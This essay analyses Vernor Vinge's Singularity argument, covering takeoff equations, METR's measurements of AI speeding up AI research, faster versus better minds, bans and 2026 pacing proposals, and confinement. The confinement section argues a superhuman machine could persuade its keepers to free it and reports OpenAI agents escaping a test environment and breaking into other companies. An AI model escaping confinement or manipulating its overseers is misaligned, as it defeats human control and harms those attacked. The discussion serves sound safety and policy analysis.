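Here A is how good the best minds are at improving minds, with human level set at 1, and dA/dt is how fast that ability grows. The constant c is the speed at the start, so c = 0.1 a year means ability initially grows by 10% a year. The exponent r measures how strongly ability feeds back into its own growth. If r is 0, ability doesn't affect the speed. If r is 1, doubling ability doubles the speed, and if r is 2, doubling ability quadruples it.

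| Value of r | Ability after ten years | Time for first doubling | Time for second doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 8.3 years | 11.7 years |
| 1 | 2.7 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years |
| 2 | has grown without limit | 5 years | 2.5 years |

With r = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many of them fit into ten years. No real process can double infinitely many times, so something outside the equation has to stop the growth.

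Doublings come faster and faster only if r is above 1. Vinge's phrase "exponential runaway" describes r = 1, where doublings come at a steady pace. The two descriptions agree only if each new mind improves on the last by a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, since any r above 0 shortens the time each further unit of improvement takes. The essay gives no value for r and no way to estimate it.

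An r above 1 is also not enough for the speed Vinge had in mind. With r = 1.2 and the same c, ability takes fifty years to grow without limit, instead of ten. Reaching the Post-Human era within a month or two requires a fast start as well as strong feedback. Whether the takeoff is what Vinge later called soft or hard also depends on c and r.

### Resistance and diminishing returns

Gregory Benford, a physicist and science fiction novelist, objected in the 1998 discussion that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". A resistive term represents drag, such as air resistance on a falling stone. Benford meant that nothing works perfectly. Equipment breaks, power fails, and the rest of humanity may attack the few who are racing ahead.

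Drag is a term subtracted from the right-hand side of the equation. If dA/dt = 0.1A<sup>2</sup> − 0.001A<sup>3</sup>, for example, growth speeds up at first, then slows, and stops at A = 100. To stop growth, the drag has to increase faster than the feedback. If the drag is only 0.05A, ability still grows without limit.

Benford's drag can therefore keep progress from becoming infinite, but minds a hundred times as able as humans would still be the Singularity in Vinge's sense. Neither man estimated how soon the drag would take effect, which is the important question. Vinge replied that there might be problems nobody had guessed, but that some supposedly fixed barriers might be misconceptions. He also expected superhuman minds to soon have their own infrastructure, which would protect them from the failures and attacks Benford described.

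Vinge took another limit, on software, more seriously. In his reply to More, he proposed "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". (Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years.) The Counterpoint states that the maximum effectiveness of software increases only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each tenfold increase in hardware power would then add the same fixed amount of effectiveness, so exponential growth in hardware power would bring only steady progress. Vinge did not claim that this was true, and admitted that he had given no way to measure effectiveness.

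Vinge said he would bet on the Counterpoint if programmers kept building the largest systems by predictable, deterministic engineering. If they turned to unpredictable methods closer to biology, he thought the world was probably heading for the Singularity. Today's leading systems do use such methods, as they are neural networks that learn from examples. That doesn't refute the Counterpoint, because a network can learn in a biological way and still need ten times the hardware for each modest gain.

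In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim and that its supporters haven't given enough evidence for it. He notes that exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear improvements in areas such as chess and weather forecasting. He also argues that good ideas become harder to find, citing *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that keeping up Moore's law takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Thorstad adds that a single slow step can hold up a whole process, and that physics limits what engineers can build.

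Chalmers had also considered diminishing returns. If one generation of machines improves on its makers by 10%, the next by 5% and the one after by 2.5%, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. He thought increasing returns were more likely, because small differences between designers can make large differences to what they design. His example was Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, while the average person invented nothing important. This is weak evidence, since it doesn't show that Turing's talent would have kept producing such results as the problems got harder.

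The figures for computer chips support a better reply to Thorstad. Chips improved by about 35% a year while research effort grew by about 7% a year. Ideas did get harder to find, but effort had to grow only a fifth as fast as the chips improved. If the chips themselves did the research, effort would grow as fast as they improved. That is five times faster than steady progress requires, so progress would accelerate.

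To include this in the equation, let β be how fast research effort must grow, relative to ability, to keep progress steady. If machines do all the research and effort rises in step with their ability, then r = 2 − β. Bloom and colleagues put β at 0.2 for chips, which gives r = 1.8, a rapid runaway. For the whole American economy they put it at 3.1, which gives r = −1.1, so progress slows down.

Intelligence could lie anywhere between these. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, estimated how many times AI software doubles in efficiency when total research effort doubles once. Their estimate ranged from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. Progress accelerates by itself if the figure is above 1, so their range allows for both runaway progress and progress that dies away.

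All these calculations assume that extra ability turns fully into extra research. If half the time on a project goes into waiting for experiments, even infinitely fast thinkers can only double its speed.

### How far AI already speeds up AI research

Researchers can now look for the feedback directly. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks. They took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI tools, yet afterwards they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. METR tried to repeat the experiment, but by February 2026 so many programmers refused to work without AI that METR considered the new data unreliable. It thought AI was probably helping programmers more than it had a year earlier.

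Because people judge their own speed so badly, surveys are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and found that Anthropic's survey of its own staff provided little evidence. This was partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

METR also studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that contestants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models the record-holding program from March 2026 and budgets of up to $10,000. The models made only small contributions.

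METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks of work by a small team, which studied the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. The team measured progress on an index that combines many benchmark tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

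METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. But it found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

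Anthropic's own estimate was similar. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in August the company publicly described its research as significantly faster because of AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

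Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if overall progress is twice as fast, AI must be speeding up the researchers by considerably more. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If each used to contribute half of the progress and only the algorithms have sped up, the algorithms must now be improving three times as fast. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, allows for a range of two to three times.

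Finding better algorithms in turn takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only the work has sped up, a two- to threefold speed-up in algorithmic progress requires the work to go four to nine times faster, the square of the result. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times, because researchers have already used up the easier ideas. Anthropic's staff report about twelve times, but METR distrusts this kind of survey.

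Computing power for experiments has probably grown too. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × compute<sup>0.45</sup>. In this model, doubling progress through labour alone takes about 3.5 times as much labour. If the compute for experiments also doubles, doubling the labour is enough.

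Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would have a strong incentive to buy them more compute, and that counting this extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. If so, AI may still have started the acceleration, but the feedback depends partly on the company's budget, so a shortage of money or chips could interrupt it.

New kinds of model can also speed up progress without such feedback. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of AI ability since 2023. Two straight lines fitted the data best, one for ordinary models and a steeper one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. METR also thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

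METR's result is consistent with an r above 1, if equal steps on its index represent equal percentage gains in ability. But the one-time jump Hanson described would look much the same over a single year. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Her calculation also takes into account Thorstad's objection that ideas keep getting harder to find, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the present pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A one-time jump will be much harder to believe if progress doubles in speed again by late 2027 and the compute for experiments has grown no faster than before.

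## Faster minds and better minds

When Vinge explains why progress would speed up, he treats greater intelligence mainly as greater speed, but later in the essay he treats speed as the lesser advantage. In a paragraph about confining a superhuman machine, he distinguishes "weak superhumanity", a human kind of mind that thinks much faster than a human brain, from "strong superhumanity", a mind that is better in kind as well as faster. He admits that he can't say precisely what the strong kind would be like. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, and that thinking about the strong kind would produce better guesses about the world after the Singularity.

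### A dog's mind at high speed

Vinge imagines running a dog's mind very fast to show the limits of speed alone. He asks whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would produce any human insight, and plainly expects the answer to be no. More time would not give a dog whatever lets people do algebra. If that is right, some other kind of mind might have insights that a human mind would never reach, however fast it ran.

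In the same paragraph, Vinge considers a mind that thinks a million times faster than the people around it.

| Time outside | Time for a mind a million times faster |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 12 days |
| 1 hour | 114 years |
| 8.8 hours | 1,000 years |
| 1 day | 2,700 years |
| 3 weeks | 57,500 years |

At a million times normal speed, the dog's thousand years would pass in about nine hours. A human mind running that fast would experience a five-second wait for a reply as 58 days.

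Vinge guesses that a weakly superhuman mind would probably "burn out in a few weeks of outside time". He gives no reason, but he probably means the mind would wear out, not the hardware. Near the end of the essay he writes that a mind whose capacity never grew would come to resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. At a million times human speed, those years would pass in a day or two of outside time. Both figures are untested. The guess also assumes that one mind runs without a break, but a program's operators can stop it and restart it from an earlier copy.

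Vinge concedes that "we might see something different" if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up. This implies that the dog is limited by how its mind is organised, and that somebody could change this. Unlike the dog, a human mind running at high speed could spend some of its thousands of years learning how minds work, and might then redesign itself. So the line between weak and strong superhumanity is firm only for minds that can't rewire themselves, and a weakly superhuman mind might soon become strongly superhuman.

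### The panel's argument about speed

The speakers in Ohio argued about the same distinction without using Vinge's terms. This may be the first recorded debate about it. Vinge doesn't speak in this part of the transcript, which is in NASA's proceedings.

Geoffrey Landis asked why anyone should expect programs that learn from the real world to become smarter than people and not just faster. Hans Moravec answered that if they are like us and faster, they *are* smarter, because they can tackle problems that we can't. People can work through almost any problem with enough paper and sharp pencils, he said, but they have only so much time. A faster mind can finish a bigger problem in the same time.

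How much larger a problem a faster mind can handle depends on how quickly the work grows with the problem's size. If the work grows in proportion to the size, a mind a million times faster can handle a problem a million times larger. If it grows with the square of the size, the problem can be only a thousand times larger. For some problems, the work grows far faster than that. Suppose a salesman looks for the shortest round trip through 20 cities by checking every possible route. Someone a million times faster who used the same method could manage only 24 cities in the same time. Mathematicians have found the shortest routes through tens of thousands of points by using better methods, not just faster checking.

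Myron Krueger supported Moravec by pointing out that people already measure one another's intelligence by speed, as when they call someone a quick study or time a test. Landis replied that we think Einstein was smart because he discovered relativity, "not for how fast he did it", and that the discovery would have been impressive even if it had taken fifty years. Krueger answered that Einstein "came up with it faster than anybody else." Moravec added that Einstein had found the right one among many possibilities.

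Krueger's reply works only if someone other than Einstein would eventually have found relativity. A discovery that ordinary minds would never make would be a real counterexample, but nobody can wait long enough to confirm that they never would. Moravec seems not to have noticed how much his own reply concedes to Landis. When there are enough possibilities to search, a faster searcher who doesn't know where to look gains very little, as the travelling salesman example shows. The quality Landis admired in Einstein may have been a sense of where to look.

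A member of the audience complained that the panel was still talking about speed and not intelligence. The first adding machine was faster than a person at one task, but nobody considered it a greater mind. The same audience member brought up the rose bush and the deer. Krueger said "We would kill it" when asked what people would do if they recognised such an intelligence.

Moravec was right that speed alone lets a mind do things people can't do in practice, but Landis was also right that this leaves something out. The panel never worked out what it was.

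### Whether some ideas are out of reach

If a human mind could understand any idea given enough time, then a fast human mind could eventually understand anything a strongly superhuman one could. The physicist David Deutsch holds a similar view. In *David Deutsch*, Patel asked him why he expects AI to be no more fundamentally intelligent than humans.

Deutsch starts from the fact that a human brain with enough time and memory can run any program that any other computer can run. Its hardware therefore limits only its speed and memory, and people can extend both with the same technology that makes other minds fast. Deutsch argues that if another mind had some special part that people lack, that part could only be another kind of computer, which exchanges signals with the rest of the mind. Engineers could build a device that sends the same signals and connect it to a person.

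Deutsch was arguing against the astronomer Martin Rees, who thinks that some beings may understand things we can't, just as we understand quantum mechanics and apes can't. Vinge makes the same argument using dogs instead of apes.

Deutsch thinks someone could give an ape a fully human intellect, but only by making intricate changes to its neurons so that it ran a human mind's program. More time alone wouldn't be enough. (He also thinks this change would be highly immoral, because it would create a person inside deficient hardware.) His view is very close to Vinge's point about the rewired dog, so the two largely agree about animals. They disagree about people because Deutsch believes that humans already have the ability that matters, creating explanations, and that it doesn't come in degrees.

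Patel doubted this. He described a cat that climbs onto a counter and jumps at a door handle, without having seen anyone do it that way. The cat seems to have formed a theory and tested it. If cats have a limited form of creativity, human creativity might have limits too. Deutsch answered that the cat's genes supply a sophisticated program, which works even in surroundings that no cat has met. He said that people telling a story about a wolf around a campfire are doing something simpler, but no animal can do it.

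Patel also brought up a literacy survey in which more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level, where people can't do things like add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said that those without brain damage could learn to, if they wanted to enough and took on the subject's culture. He mentioned relatives who had to migrate and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. This answer is hard to refute, because Deutsch can attribute any failure to a lack of motivation or background. Patel thought it simpler to suppose that some people are less able.

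The weakest step in Deutsch's argument is the one from running programs to having ideas. A universal computer can run any program it is given, but it doesn't find the program by itself. With enough extra memory, a dog's brain might also be able to run a human mind's program, but dogs don't develop human minds on their own. Deutsch's argument shows at most that a suitably altered person could have any idea that another mind can have. Such a person might well be superhuman by Vinge's definition, which includes people with computers joined to their brains. So even if Deutsch is right, strong superhumanity could still be possible, but people would be able to become strongly superhuman themselves.

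The dog argument overlooks the fact that people, unlike dogs, can follow an explanation. Hanson found the same gap in Vinge's comparison with a goldfish. People have learned quantum mechanics with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, which suggests that human minds can reach far beyond what they were selected for, though it doesn't show that their reach is unlimited.

### Copies, teams and unlimited paper

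Three cases help to separate time from other kinds of limit.

Suppose engineers could copy the mind of a good mathematician and run a million copies at normal speed. In one year they would do as much thinking as a single copy running a million times faster. But no copy could follow a line of thought for longer than that year, and all of them would start with the same habits and blind spots. If Deutsch is right, they could solve any solvable problem given enough time, by passing results to one another. If human minds have built-in limits, all the copies would fail on the same problems. An observer, though, could not tell a very hard problem from one the copies could never solve.

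A well-run team has fewer shared blind spots because its members know different things. Vinge suggests using computer networks to make teams more effective than their members, and treating what the group does as the work of a "combination organism". Engineers can build an airliner that none of them fully understands, which is good evidence that a group's achievements aren't limited to what one person can understand. This also raises a difficulty for Deutsch, because if no member understands the whole, it isn't clear who does, and some discoveries may require one mind to consider two distant facts together.

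With unlimited paper and time, one person could carry out by hand every step of any program, including a strongly superhuman one. A modern AI chip does about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and a person doing one operation a second would need about 32 million years to repeat one second of its work. The person would end up with the machine's answer but might have no idea why it was right, like the man in John Searle's thought experiment who answers Chinese messages by following rules. Deutsch could reply that the person could stop and study the steps until they made sense. That should work if the program's reasoning has a shorter explanation. But if the answer depends on billions of small numerical settings and no shorter explanation exists, there may be nothing to understand except the calculation itself.

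This last case suggests that the disagreement is partly about the world, not only about minds. A fast human mind could understand a great deal if the important truths have explanations short enough for people to hold in their heads. If many of them don't, a mind with a larger working memory could directly understand truths that a fast human could only check.

### Bostrom's three forms

Nick Bostrom replaced Vinge's two categories with three in his book *Superintelligence* (2014): speed, collective and quality superintelligence. *Speed superintelligence*, an entry in an online reference work, defines the first as a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster, which is what Vinge called weak superhumanity. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance is far beyond that of any existing group. *Quality superintelligence* gives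 Bostrom's definition of the third as a system at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent".

The collective form is a useful addition because Vinge's terms have no obvious place for the million copies or the team. Vinge listed networks and their users among his routes to the Singularity, but never said whether the resulting mind would be weakly or strongly superhuman. Bostrom's quality form is close to strong superhumanity but also requires a minimum speed, so a mind that needed centuries for each thought would not qualify, however deep its thoughts were.

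*Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, draws a comparison with baking, in which a better baker might bake a cake faster, bake more cakes or bake better cakes. Adding people is usually a poorer substitute for speed than it seems. Someone who works ten times faster will find a fact on the Internet in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching separately may be only slightly quicker than one. A group also has to divide the work and spend time communicating. The guide tentatively concludes that one fast mind can do anything a comparable group can do, at least as well. The obvious exception is a group with varied knowledge, although a single fast mind could in principle learn to vary its approach too.

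Bostrom thought that the three forms differ in "direct reach", the tasks each is immediately good at, but have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually create the others. A fast mind could design a better one, for instance. But a fast dog would never design anything, so the claim holds only for minds that are already good enough to improve on themselves, and Bostrom had to assume that human minds are. This is a weaker assumption than Deutsch's, because a mind could learn to build a better one without being able to understand everything.

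Bostrom also made Vinge's factor of a million seem less far-fetched by estimating that electronic components run about ten million times faster than neurons. But a brain has billions of neurons working at once, so a machine with fewer parts would lose some of its speed advantage by doing in sequence what the brain does simultaneously.

### What present AI systems are better at

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on superintelligence (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists six advantages of digital minds over biological ones that grow with computing power: faster input and output, faster internal processing, larger memory, the ability to move to new hardware, perfect copying, and the ability to share what one copy has learned with all the others. These are advantages of speed, memory and number, and none is in itself a better way of thinking. Several already exist. For example,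 a language model can take in several books in seconds that would take a person days to read.

Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. A weakly superhuman mind might meet this standard. Ten thousand experts working for ten years put in 100,000 years of work, which a single mind running a million times faster than a human could match in about five weeks, roughly when Vinge expected it to burn out. So a system that many researchers would now call superintelligent needn't be strongly superhuman in Vinge's sense.

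They also mention a possible advantage of slow human communication, citing Neil Lawrence's argument that because people can exchange so little information, they have to form deep, simplified models of the world and of one another. Machines that exchange data freely may never need such models. If so, more speed could make one kind of insight less likely, although language models seem to pick up many human abstractions from human writing.

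Chess provides the most direct evidence about quality. Early programs beat people largely by examining far more moves. AlphaZero, a later program that learned by playing against itself, also seems to have concepts that people lack. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its internal representations for concepts that appear in its games but not in human ones. They then gave four grandmasters puzzles based on these concepts, showed them AlphaZero's solutions and tested them on new puzzles. The grandmasters chose AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing the solutions and in 24 of 52 afterwards, as calculated from each player's percentages. One grandmaster improved from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, while another improved by one puzzle.

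One concept included giving up the queen, the most valuable piece, for a long-term advantage in position. Another involved seeking space on the board instead of winning back lost material. The grandmaster who studied this second concept seems not to have learned it, having found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but rejected its move in another afterwards.

The results partly support Deutsch, because people could learn at least some of what the machine knew. But the study had no comparison group, so practice or easier puzzles might explain part of the improvement. Schut and colleagues had also kept only concepts that they could teach to another AI system, which would tend to exclude the hardest ones to learn. AlphaZero's history also blurs Vinge's distinction between faster and better minds, because the system became better in kind by playing an enormous number of games very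 quickly while its learning method changed its network.

Chess is a narrow field, and the wider question is whether machines can have original ideas in others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) returns to Landis's example to support the view that they could. It accepts that insight is more than calculation, because Einstein and the mathematician Ramanujan outshone students who could calculate about as well, but argues that there is no reason in principle why AI couldn't surpass people in insight too.

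Mathematics now offers evidence that it can. Speed, numbers and earlier human work explain part of the recent success. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, points to the human research that came before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. But these factors don't seem to explain all of the success. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical papers produced by AI, and Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, writes that all 372 of them contain "clever new ideas", which people would call insight if they came from a person.

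Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of these results, but he has no doubt that mathematicians could use the ideas if and when they understood them. He evidently thinks people can learn the ideas. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, looked harder to understand. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, describes a four-page announcement and a formal proof of 17 million lines of computer code. At one line a second, a person would need 197 days without sleep just to read it. But the mathematician Michael Rubinstein has since confirmed a 76,000-line version, which would take 21 hours to read.

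## Whether it could be prevented, confined or steered

Vinge argued that people could not safely confine a superhuman machine, and in doing so he distinguished faster minds from better ones. He also thought that nobody could stop others from building such a machine, and that built-in rules would make it safe only by making it less capable. He thought people might still be able to influence how the Singularity began.

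### Why Vinge thought a ban would fail

Vinge writes that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. He argues that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage so compelling that forbidding such advances by law or custom "merely assures that someone else will get them first". His only example of such a law is the ban in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* on machines made in the likeness of the human mind.

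The argument has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to today's AI companies. Suppose companies A and B each choose whether to slow down or race. These invented numbers show how much A values each outcome, and B's values mirror them.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3 | 1 |
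| A races | 4 | 2 |

A gains one point by racing, whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 points each, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. Governments could likewise fear the Singularity and still work towards it.

A reliable penalty of more than one point for racing would make slowing down the better choice in both columns. Vinge assumes that nobody could impose such a penalty on everyone.

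Fear of losing control of its own machine might also lower the value A places on racing while B slows down, say from 4 to 2.5. A would then race only if it didn't trust B to slow down too. A government in deadly fear of superhuman machines would presumably not put a high value on building the first one. So in the case Vinge presents as the most hopeless, where all governments are afraid, they would have good reason to keep an agreement.

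Vinge could answer that one reckless group would be enough to make prevention fail. This matters more if a small group could do the work cheaply. Training a leading AI model now takes a data center that few organisations can afford and that would be hard to hide. But as methods improve, the same result takes less computing power, so inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller machines.

### Technologies that governments have restrained

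Real bans have had mixed results. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but more than sixty years later only nine countries have them. Nuclear weapons give an enormous military advantage, but the material for a bomb is hard to make and inspectors can often detect the work. Many countries also rely on an ally's weapons instead of building their own.

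Biological weapons fit Vinge's argument better. The 1972 convention banned them but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Even so, most countries kept to the ban, and the Soviet Union gained no decisive advantage by breaking it.

Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but nobody is known to have cloned a person. Many countries forbid human cloning, and a country that allowed it would gain very little. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 covered more valuable products, the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Its members restricted trade in those chemicals with nonmember countries, which worked like the penalty in the example above. Manufacturers could also switch to substitutes.

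These cases show that a ban does not always just let someone else get ahead, but they are less encouraging about AI. A more intelligent machine would be useful for almost everything and has no obvious substitute, so a ban would depend heavily on inspection and penalties. The limits on nuclear weapons also came after several countries had built them. If Vinge is right that a single superhuman machine could be enough to end the human era, limits on AI that came only after such machines were built could be too late.

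Vinge doesn't distinguish preventing the Singularity from delaying it. His claim that it can't be prevented has no deadline, so a ban that held for fifty years and then failed would be consistent with it. But a fifty-year delay would matter a great deal to people who wanted time to make the machines safe, and most proposals in 2026 aim only for delay.

### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement about the automation of AI research. They included Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The signatories accept Vinge's main premise, writing that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They conclude that people need a way to slow down together, whereas Vinge concluded that no restraint would work.

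The AI lab employees asked the US government only to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, defends preparing early because without the groundwork people might be unable to coordinate, or might have to use much worse methods. OpenAI endorsed the effort and expected that the world would need to pace AI progress at some point.

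Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wants to slow down and outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the most advanced development. He still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons, close to Vinge's, is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also expects great benefits from AI and believes that people can build it safely.

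The speed limit is meant to slow the runaway itself by making a company wait, after training a leading model, before using it to help build the next one. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted 14 days for now and may extend it.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the first generation of self-improving AI takes 180 days to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Without a fixed wait between generations, any number of them would fit into 360 days.

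| Wait before each generation | Time for ten generations | Most generations possible in any later year |
|---|---|---|
| none | just under 360 days | no limit |
| 14 days | about 500 days | 26 |
| 60 days | about 960 days | 6 |
| 90 days | about 1,260 days | 4 |

Vinge expected each generation to arrive on a "still-shorter time scale," but any fixed wait between generations stops that time from shrinking indefinitely. At 26 generations a year, people would still have only two weeks to study each new model. The wait also restrains only the companies that observe it, and it doesn't limit how much a single generation improves on the last or stop an older model from working in the meantime.

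Anthropic has taken some steps on its own. It delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and its alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what its makers intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. So a company can show some restraint on its own, but competition keeps it small. Anthropic also adopted 14 days rather than the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommended, a gap that BNN Bloomberg connects with pressure from investors and rivals.

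According to the summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei answers the concern about other countries by arguing that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions, and has other ways to hold it back, such as restricting exports of advanced chips. This is a good reply to the claim that a country that slows down simply loses its lead, since a country that is a year ahead can spend six months on safety and still be first. But it can do so only once, and not at all if its own companies are racing one another, which is why Amodei wants the rules in law.

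David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, rejects the whole approach. In September, after Amodei's first essay on the subject, he told the companies to slow down on their own if they wanted to. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks wants the companies to be disciplined through product liability rather than a system of government approval. In November he called Amodei's new plan "regulatory capture", arguing that the rules would impose fixed costs that large companies could absorb but makers of small custom models could not.

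The first objection overlooks the prisoner's dilemma, in which a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still lose by slowing down alone. The second is more serious, because a rule can reduce danger and also protect the companies that asked for it. Lawmakers could exempt small models, but VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, point out that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and alter.

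By early December the proposals had produced no new laws. The companies had signed an accord at the White House on 29 September, which *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up as an agreement to press ahead and police themselves. This fits Vinge's pessimism, though eleven weeks is a short time to judge any legislation. He expected people who wanted the advantage to ignore a ban, and did not foresee that several of them, all leading developers, would publicly ask for binding limits on themselves.

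### Drexler's confinement

If nobody can prevent superhuman machines, people might still be able to contain them. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) is mainly about nanotechnology, which means building materials and machines atom by atom. Vinge credits Drexler with "spectacular insight" into how far technology might go. Drexler agreed with Vinge that superhuman intelligence would come soon and would threaten the human position, but he argued that people could confine such machines with rules or physical barriers, examine their results, and use only what was safe.

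Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". A mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would have the equivalent of years to plan in a few minutes of their time, and he had little doubt that it would eventually get them to free it.

Vinge's argument that a confined machine would get free assumes that it wants to. A person locked in a house would want to, but Vinge gives no reason why a machine must. Its keepers could also decide how long it runs. If it thought a million times faster than they did, as in Vinge's example, each run of a thousandth of a second would give it about 17 minutes to think.

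Drexler's plan depends most on whether people can check the machine's answers. A simple program can confirm each step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, however clever or untrustworthy the proof's author. To check advice about running a company or designing a drug, the keepers would have to understand it or try it. Confinement is therefore most reliable for the answers that are easiest to check, which are only some of the answers people would want.

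Commercial developers have mostly not tried to keep to that limit. They connect their leading systems to the Internet and let them act for customers, because this is much of what customers pay for. Barriers have also failed in testing. In July 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had left a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies. Ordinary security failures may therefore defeat confinement before machines are fast enough for Vinge's objection to matter.

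### Whether safe machines would be less able

The other kind of safeguard is to build rules into the machine's mind. Vinge cites Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human being. He calls this idea a wonderful dream, in which a willing servant a thousand times as capable as its owner could satisfy the owner's every safe wish and still have 99.9% of its time free.

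Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would produce a machine "clearly inferior to the unfettered versions", and that competition would then favour the more dangerous machines. This would happen only if the rules made machines less capable, the loss was large enough for buyers to care about, and buyers or developers preferred the extra ability to the extra safety.

Researchers have tested the first requirement on language models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on people's judgements of their answers. This made the models worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation, a loss researchers call an "alignment tax". Mixing in text from the original training greatly reduced the loss. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an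 ordinary model more than a hundred times its size.

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic used similar methods in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). After training, small models lost a good deal of ability, while large ones did as well as before or better on most tests. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted to some extent, since a model can avoid harm by refusing to answer.

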